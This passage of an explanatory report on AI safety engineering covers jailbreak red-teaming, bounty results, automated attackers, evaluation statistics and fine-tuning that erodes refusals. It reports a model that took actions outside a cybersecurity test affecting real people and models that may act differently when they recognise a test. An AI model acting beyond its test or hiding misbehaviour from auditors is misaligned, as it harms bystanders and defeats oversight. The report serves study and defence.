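If some attacks will always succeed, developers can also try to make the resulting replies less useful to the attacker. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does this with replies that look harmful but contain no workable instructions. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy system that attracts intruders.

The training makes both harmful replies and honeypots less likely, so the model should still refuse if it can. It also ranks the honeypot above the harmful reply, with a loss similar to the one in direct preference optimisation:

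−log σ( β [s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m] )

where s is the average log-probability per token of a reply and m is the margin by which the honeypot should win.

Many automated judges don't reliably distinguish harmful replies from honeypots. A group of them flagged 93 percent of the harmful replies in the training data and 91 percent of the honeypots. A stricter judge, which assessed whether a reply would be of practical use, flagged 78 percent of the harmful replies and 36 percent of the honeypots. An attacker who relied on one of the judges in the first group to pick out successes would therefore collect a lot of useless text.

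Simko and colleagues added honeypots to two existing defences, one of them circuit breakers, on two models with about 8 billion weights each, and tried two kinds of attack. The attacks' average success rate fell in seven of the eight combinations of defence, model and attack, and by about 12 points overall. In the eighth, an adaptive attacker's success rate against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers rose from 47 to 55 percent. The models' general ability fell by at most about 1.5 points.

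The adaptive attacker still succeeded more than half the time against every model trained with honeypots, so the main benefit was that the replies it obtained were less useful. For one of the models, people rated on a scale from 0 to 4 how useful these replies were. Honeypot training lowered the average from 2.43 to 1.71 with one defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with another, circuit breakers. It did not consistently help against a stronger attack that aimed directly at obtaining usable instructions.

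Honeypots, which give attackers convincing but useless replies, work only where the harm depends on the reply being accurate. Someone who gets a useless recipe for a weapon can't build the weapon. Honeypots don't work for an airline's assistant that must not make false promises of refunds, because the convincing but worthless reply would itself be a false promise.

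## What can red-team evaluation show?

Developers can use red-teaming to test whether adversarial training or classifiers work. A single bad reply proves that a model can fail, and with a representative sample of prompts, testers can also estimate how often it fails. They can't prove that it never fails, and a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety if the testers lacked skill or the judge scoring the replies made mistakes.

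### Who does the testing

Two papers from 2022 shaped later red-teaming of language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to try to elicit harmful replies from models, and collected 38,961 attacks. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no clear trend. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one model to write test questions and a classifier to detect offensive replies, and found tens of thousands of them from a chatbot with 280 billion weights.

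Expert testers work more slowly but know what a dangerous answer looks like. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the practice at Scale AI, a company that sells such tests. Its graders first rate how harmful a request is without seeing the reply, because the same request looks more malicious with a dangerous reply than with a harmless one. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. The team also writes four versions of a request on each topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses a legitimate question also fails.

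A bounty programme pays anyone who finds a serious failure, which attracts people a company would not have thought to hire. In Anthropic's public contest of February 2025, participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Government testers can bring knowledge of national security and may get access that the public doesn't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute unprotected versions of its models, internal documents, and the scores its classifiers assigned to each attempt. The two agencies found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of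 fixing a single vulnerability. They also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic says that bug bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge.

### How many clean trials are enough?

These testers all look for the worst inputs, so their success rate is a poor measure of how often failures occur in ordinary use. To estimate how often its assistant makes false promises, the airline would need a random sample of real passenger conversations.

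Suppose the assistant fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean test 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the airline needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If one false promise turns up, it needs about 47,000 in total to make the same claim.

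The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

| True failure rate | In 100 trials | In 3,000 trials | In 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

The top left figure also applies to attacks. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

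The 30,000 conversations have to differ from one another. If the airline wrote 300 passenger messages and ran each 100 times, a clean result would show that the assistant handles those 300 messages well. But the test would sample only 300 of the messages passengers might write, and 1 percent of all possible wordings could still reliably produce a false promise.

The test conversations also have to come from the same population as the real ones. Suppose an airline's assistant makes false promises only when a passenger claims that an employee has already agreed to a refund. One passenger in 1,000 makes this claim, and the assistant responds with a false promise 30 percent of the time. If the test included no such passengers, the airline could run a million conversations without seeing a false promise, yet the real rate would be 3 in 10,000. If passengers learned that the claim worked and more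 of them made it, the rate would rise towards 30 percent.

Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. These hours are not independent either, because the same testers tend to return to the same ideas, so the rule of three does not establish that the rate is below one discovery per 570 hours.

### Failures that a test doesn't reach

Studying very rare failures by direct testing takes a great many trials. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolated from the queries in a small test that were most likely to produce a bad output. This method requires estimating the probability of a bad output even for queries that have not produced one.

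Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate that probability from the model's own numbers. For a request x, they want

H(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all harmful continuations y of a given length

There are too many possible continuations to list, so at each step the method keeps only the most probable next tokens. It keeps enough of them to cover a share α of the probability, up to a fixed number of branches. A judge model labels the finished continuations, and the method adds up the probabilities of those labelled harmful.

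One study tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests. When the models always picked the most probable token, the attack success rate was zero for all four. But the estimated probability of a harmful continuation was 0.4 percent for each of two Qwen models and 21 percent for a Mistral model. Sampling a few replies from the Mistral model would probably have produced some harmful ones.

Kapoor and colleagues then put each request into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest probability, which was about 91 percent for the Qwen models and 78 percent for Mistral. The Qwen models, which had looked safest on plain requests, were therefore more exposed to attack, and their refusals and low hidden probabilities had not indicated this.

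This method can miss harmful text, so a low figure is not a guarantee. If α is 0.95 and the continuation is 20 tokens long (invented values), the branches the method keeps might cover as little as 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of the total probability, and the rest could contain harmful text. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which an airline that rents a model from a supplier may not have.

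### Anvil and the bounty hunters

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated system had outperformed the people in its bounty programmes. Anthropic later published the details and the system's name, Anvil. Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel, each of which attacks a protected model and uses the reply to adjust its next attempt.

The main comparison concerned safeguards against biological weapons. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, Anthropic used eight questions from its bounty programmes and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 combinations. For each, it compared the most serious jailbreak Anvil found with the best human submission from programmes held between 20 April and 11 September. Anvil did better in 23 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the programmes had been open for weeks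 or months.

The task had become hard for human testers. In one programme, they spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's post. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so volume doesn't explain its lead. However, Anvil has tools for probing classifier scores that outside attackers would not normally have.

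People still found strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic sorted samples of human and Anvil attacks into 54 types of strategy. Both used 30 of them, only the humans used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Anvil's strategies usually scored higher, but a developer who relied on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the types. Bounties therefore remain useful even where a program finds worse failures faster.

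Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside experts on cyberattack tasks. The experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. After reading the records, Anthropic rejected 9 of the 11 because the experts had used a second, less protected model for part of the work. Anvil succeeded in all 24, with its first success in each taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. Excluding the experts' two-model successes makes sense for measuring how much the protected model helps, but it makes the results less informative about what attackers can achieve, because a real attacker could also use a second model.

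Red-team evaluation lets Anthropic measure how much effort an attack takes. On the cyber tasks, turning on the safeguards increased the number of messages Anvil needed by up to 28 times. These results don't give the failure rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also checked its tests against real traffic, which red teams can rarely do. The tests covered safeguards meant to stop people from extracting the private reasoning that its models write before they answer. The table compares older and newer versions of these safeguards.

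| Measure | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Extraction success in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Extraction success in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Each request figure is the number of requests Anvil had to send before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. Judged by the stored attacks, the safeguards had become about 80 times better. But an attacker that adapted needed only about three times as many requests, and on Opus 5 the success rate in real traffic fell by a little more than half. Replaying old attacks therefore greatly exaggerated the improvement for that model. All the measures showed some improvement, but Anthropic had changed other defences in the same period and does not attribute all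 of the improvement to Anvil.

Outsiders can't easily copy the method with a public version of Claude. The attacking model's safeguards blocked up to 97 percent of the sessions when Anthropic switched them on.

### What counts as a success

When a red-team evaluation produces thousands of replies, a program usually decides which ones are failures. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compares two automatic judges on the same replies from seven open models, each of which was given 250 harmful prompts. The first judge looked for standard refusal phrases and counted nearly every reply without one as a successful attack. The second was a language model that labelled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks for three of the models and for all seven together.

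| Model | No refusal phrase found | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 62.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| All seven models | 27.0 | 29.1 | 2.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the least safe of the seven models by the first measure, the second safest by the second and the safest by the third. Much of the difference arose because the first judge's list of refusal phrases used only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals such as "I can't" when the model wrote them with a curly one. This happened in at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's replies, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points.

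The choice between the second and third measures matters even more, because it changes the overall rate by a factor of eleven. Niloy and Rahaman had already seen the results when they decided to count partly harmful replies, and they had not yet checked the judge against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. An attack success rate means very little unless the study reports how it treated partial answers.

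A developer also needs more trials if the judge misses some failures. If the airline's judge catches 80 percent of false promises, 30,000 conversations without a flag only support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 8,000. The airline would need 37,500 to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. False alarms add review time, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of good replies would leave a person about 300 to read.

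Even when everyone agrees on the failures, the failure rate depends on what the tester divides by. Anthropic's 2025 contest had four winning teams, which is one per 85 participants, one per 925 hours of work, or one per 75,000 chats. A company that wanted to look safe would quote the last figure, but the first two are more relevant to someone worried about a determined group of attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100 percent for three of their four models. They sampled 100 replies to each request with each of 18 templates, and counted the request as broken if any of those 1,800 replies was harmful. By that standard, even an attack that rarely works will break most requests, so the figure doesn't distinguish a fairly resistant model from a weak one.

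A low attack success rate can also mislead, since a model can reach zero by refusing everything. Testers therefore need to include harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

### Training on the test

A test loses value once developers have used it to improve the model. The clearest case is training on the test questions or close copies of them, as Anthropic did with the scenarios that Claude Sonnet 4.5 later passed easily.

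Developers can also overfit a test without training on it, by using it to choose among many versions of a model. Skye and Eam let an agent score each attempted repair on the same 338 questions, and the agent finally chose the 53rd attempt. When a version is chosen for its score, some of its lead over the others is luck, which doesn't carry over to new questions. That probably helps explain why the repaired model exceeded its limit on needless refusals only on questions the agent had not seen.

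Skye and Eam recommend holding back whole kinds of scenario, having people as well as models do the review, and testing on different models. An airline could also have a second team write the final test without seeing the training conversations.

### When the model recognises a test

The statistics assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. That has become doubtful for the strongest models, which often detect that they are being tested.

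Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by looking at its models' internal activity during automated audits. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

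The size of that effect could matter a great deal. Suppose an audit finds bad behaviour in 1 percent of transcripts, all of them among the 57 percent where awareness played no part. If the other 43 percent would otherwise have gone the same way, the true rate is about 1.8 percent. If the model was on the point of misbehaving in every one of them and held back because it noticed the test, the true rate is 44 percent. The second case is extreme, but the published score can't rule it out. (A model might also behave worse in a test, if it decides that nothing in it is real.)

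An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how this uncertainty affects how we interpret a result. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity puzzle on a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

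Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few runs the rate for that setup could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test. An improvement from training should continue in real use, but one that depends on recognising the test might not.

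Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models, but lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

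Bayes' rule shows how much that last doubt weakens the evidence from a passed audit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned and that a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only 5 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6 percent, but if it would pass 60 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6 percent. Running the same audit again wouldn't help much, since a model that recognised the test once would probably recognise it again.

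METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The reviewers had started before that and did not have this access. Fuller access would let evaluators examine evidence that a model can't influence by behaving well in a test, such as records of its training and everyday use inside the company.

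## Does trained behaviour survive further fine-tuning?

A red-team result applies to the weights the testers attacked, and companies often change those weights afterwards. The airline might take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on a few thousand customer conversations to teach it the airline's tone and procedures. OpenAI and other suppliers sell this as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the supplier trains a private copy of the model. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer can't test the result.

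### Harmless data, more harmful answers

The finding that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary requests and answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

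| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on a small amount of deliberately harmful data did far more damage than fine-tuning on harmless data, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to about 90 percent. Harmless data weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, so a test limited to violence could have missed much of the problem.

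Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it. For instance, if every example in the airline's data shows an assistant doing what a customer asks, the data fits the rule "always comply" as well as it fits the model's original rule.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed the more specific explanation that safety training could make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base version's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The base version had no safety training, but it had already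 learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

Existing safety training seems to do largely that. When the team compared chat and base models along the same harmful answers, their probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models became much more likely to continue it, with success rates rising from near zero to over 50 percent. In general,

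P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

and training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. Suppose the airline's assistant opens its reply to an improper request with "Certainly" 0.1 percent of the time, and goes on to comply in 90 percent of those cases. It complies in 0.09 percent of cases overall. If fine-tuning on friendly conversations raises the chance of "Certainly" to 20 percent, the overall rate becomes 18 percent, even though the second factor hasn't changed. (These numbers are invented.)

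Ordinary training data rarely teaches a model to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning can't penalise a continuation that the model never generates. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful reply 57 percent of the time, and the retrained model 4.5 percent. The retrained model also lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data, though harmful data could still make it unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another method, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

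Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked inside the network for what changes when fine-tuning weakens safety training. In their worst case, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered from near zero to 85.7 percent, but lowered its accuracy on science questions by only about 10 percent. Safety collapsed about as badly when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with safety training, which is evidence against an earlier theory that a few unusual, conflicting examples cause the collapse.

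They then measured how strongly each layer favoured refusing or complying. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. Swapping activations between the original and fine-tuned models confirmed that the late layers determined whether the model refused or complied. So the fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but this no longer determines how it replies. That fits the earlier finding about opening words, since the last layers produce the probabilities for those words.

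*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other proposed causes, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights, and that fine-tuning lets a model move back towards the behaviour it learned in its much larger pretraining. More than one of these could be true.

### The loss varies

Some fine-tuning barely weakens a model's safety training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to sort news articles by topic, and its rate of harmful answers on one test rose only from 7 to 8 percent.

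The random seed used in fine-tuning also affects how often a model complies with unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved 150 versions. Fine-tuning made the models comply with more unsafe requests in every setup. In the most extreme case, models trained with the same data and settings complied with 73 or 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. If the airline compared two datasets with one training run each, it could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the data.

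The Canadian team also trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which did far less harm. They concluded that the damage comes mainly from unfamiliar content or formatting. The team describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If they used those, a simpler explanation for some of the increase may be that a base model was learning to answer requests, which training on its own answers would hardly teach it.

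When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes an open model itself would have to add its own safeguards.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that a reinforcement learning technique normally used to improve a model's behaviour can also remove its safety training. The technique strengthens whatever behaviour the reward favours. Very little training made all 15 language models in the experiment more permissive, including on kinds of harm that the training did not cover. Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual capability tests whenever they adapt a model.

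Developers have tried to build in resistance to such retraining, but *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models, found current defences of this kind largely unsuccessful. (The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* held out longer because an attacker had to put the missing knowledge back.)

### Training models to reason

A developer's own later training can also make a model less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested versions of Olmo 3 saved after each stage of training. On one set of harmful requests, the ordinary assistant gave unsafe answers 4.8 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8 percent after the later stages. The rate for the version trained to reason at length rose from 13.8 to 15.3 percent. On a second set, the reasoning version improved slightly over the same stages but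 still finished less safe than the ordinary assistant. The two versions had different training data, so the difference in safety may not be due to reasoning.

Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest increase could be due to chance. The airline should therefore test its assistant in the mode passengers will use.

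### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning does most of its damage to the opening words, a developer can limit how far those words change. Qi and colleagues multiplied the training signal for each token by

w = 2σ(−β log(π / π₀))

where π is the current model's probability for the token and π₀ is the original model's. The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If fine-tuning doubles a token's probability, w falls to 0.4 for the third token but only to 0.97 for the thirtieth, so the model can still learn the new task.

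The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks. Before fine-tuning, the share was 1.5 percent for Llama 2 and 1.8 percent for Gemma.

| Task | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
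| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Training on these tasks caused little loss in Gemma. The constraint prevented most of the loss in Llama 2, but the model's accuracy in mathematics after training was 37.4 percent with the constraint, compared with 41.7 percent without it.

Wang and colleagues constrained particular words wherever they appeared. They compared a chat model with its base version and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Their main tests were harsher, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. After a Qwen model was trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, 94.5 percent of harmful requests succeeded on one test. The early-token constraint reduced this only to 80 percent and eliminated the gain in mathematics. Constraining the 50 tokens reduced it to 29.5 percent,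 still about four times the original model's 7 percent, and kept nearly all of the gain.

### Mixing in safety examples

A simpler precaution is to include refusals of harmful requests in the new training data. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training was 21.8 percent, compared with 31.8 percent without them. Adding 1,000 worked no better, and the rate remained well above the 5.5 percent measured before fine-tuning.

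The source of the examples matters a great deal. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model write its own requests on safety topics and answer them. A second model checked the answers, and the team replaced the unsafe ones with safe replies. These examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data for five new tasks. The table compares the average percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning with these examples and with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails.

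| Model | No safety examples | Aegis | BeaverTails | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 13.7 |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse, so a dataset with "safety" in its description won't necessarily help. Examples generated by the models themselves helped all four. For OLMo 2, whose developers published their safety data, these examples worked about as well as the original data. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral lost nine points on one of them.

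Choosing safety examples carefully also helps. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 150 randomly chosen safety examples lowered a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.48, while 150 clear refusals covering different kinds of harm lowered it to 1.19.

*DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in the training data for three models and found that fewer harmful answers generally came with more refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal. Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can offset some of this. In the smaller of the two models that Gupta and colleagues trained, these examples cut refusals of plain harmless requests from 44–55 percent to 14–19 percent.

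### Repairing a model afterwards

If the refusal signal survives inside a fine-tuned model, restoring refusals should take little training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that a single well-chosen example of a refusal was enough for several open models. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned to summarise conversations answered 30.9 percent of harmful requests before training on the example and none afterwards, and it summarised as well as before. The rates for Mistral and Qwen models fell to slightly below their levels before fine-tuning, which were 23.6 and 12.1 percent.

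The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1 with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts. Training on database queries had raised the model's failure rate from 0 to 12.4 percent, so a supplier's service doesn't always prevent the loss, and the repair brought the rate back to 0. These results are impressive, but zero failures on 330 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 1 percent. The study's main tests of usefulness also leave out harmless requests that look harmful, which a model trained on a flat refusal might start to reject.

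Reasoning models may be harder to repair. Latif and colleagues tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen model, using 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. At each step, they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored their replies, and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. A second term pulled the weights back towards their starting values. Unsafe replies fell from 15.4 to 9.9 percent, and the model solved only one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. Without the second term, unsafe replies fell only to 13.8 percent, which could be chance. The result comes from one training run on one model, and the same Claude model judged the replies in both training and testing.

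In November 2026, Skye and Eam left the entire repair of the stripped Gemma 4 model to an agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent wrote the training data, fine-tuned the model and studied the results. Each attempt restarted from the damaged model, so the agent had to improve its data instead of just training for longer.

In one of its training conversations, a user wants to tell a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it. The assistant declines to write the lie, offers an honest progress report instead, and writes it when the user agrees. The airline could use the same pattern for refunds, with the assistant declining to promise money and explaining what the passenger can claim.

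On questions the agent had not seen, harmful assistance fell from 470 to 1 of 663 judgements, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0 to 25 of 348. A grading model judged each answer three times, so the 663 judgements cover only 221 harmful requests, and one failure among 221 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 percent. Skye and Eam did not test the repaired model against jailbreaks or fine-tune it again. The repair was itself a round of fine-tuning, so another round might well undo it.

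## When does training do better than prompting?

Training has the advantage when users try to talk the model out of its instructions, or when the right behaviour depends on distinctions that are hard to write down. When the desired behaviour is easy to describe, a good prompt often works better than a modest amount of training. Prompting also avoids the risk that further training will weaken the model's refusals. An airline that keeps its refund rules in a system prompt, for example, leaves the weights as the supplier tested them.

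### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on lists of 500 concepts. The model had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on 72 answers containing the concept.

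A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the request (i) and its fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that praised the bridge and ignored the question would therefore score nothing. The table shows average scores for two Gemma 2 models. LoReFT is a light form of fine-tuning, like LoRA, but learns small changes to the activations instead of the weights.

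| Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The methods performed almost equally well on the smaller model, but the prompt did much better on the larger one. The study's headline averages are 0.894 for prompts and 0.676 for full fine-tuning, but this gap is exaggerated because the fine-tuning average covers only the smaller model and 20 of the concepts.

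Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) remark in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison can seem unfair, since the model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions. This matters to someone who wants to know what a prompt can do without such training, but less to the airline, which gets that training with any assistant it rents.

### Letting a program write the prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave training a much larger budget than prompting, but prompting still did better on average. For the prompting, the researchers left a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights unchanged and used a program to improve its prompts. The program runs the model on a few tasks, then a language model reads the transcripts and any error messages and suggests new wording. If the new prompt scores higher on those tasks, the program keeps it and tests it on more tasks. It continues to develop any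 prompt that does best on at least one example, so it doesn't get stuck refining a single early success.

For comparison, the team trained the same model by reinforcement learning, with 24,000 attempts for each of six tasks. The prompt optimiser used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| | Average of six tasks | Competition mathematics | Delegating work without exposing private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and weights | 45.2 | 27.3 | 80.8 |
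| Reinforcement learning | 48.9 | 38.0 | 86.7 |
| Optimised prompt | 54.9 | 32.0 | 91.9 |

Agrawal and colleagues think the optimiser learns faster because it uses a description of what went wrong. "The reply offered a certificate to a passenger without insurance" is more useful than a score of zero, which is all that reinforcement learning would get from the same failure. Reinforcement learning did better only on the mathematics problems, by about two problems out of 30. But the result may not hold with more training, because reinforcement learning had only 24,000 attempts and some projects use hundreds of thousands.

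Prompts optimised for Qwen3 also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average from 53.0 to 62.0. An airline that changed suppliers could therefore keep its prompt, but it would have to repeat any fine-tuning. It would keep paying for the prompt, though, because suppliers charge for input tokens as well as output tokens.

Prompts can be fragile too. By running the optimiser in reverse, the researchers found that adding a few irrelevant facts to a prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 76 to 10 percent. The model mostly wrote out the answer placeholder instead of an answer. An airline should therefore retest its assistant after any edit to the prompt, even one that looks harmless.

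### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

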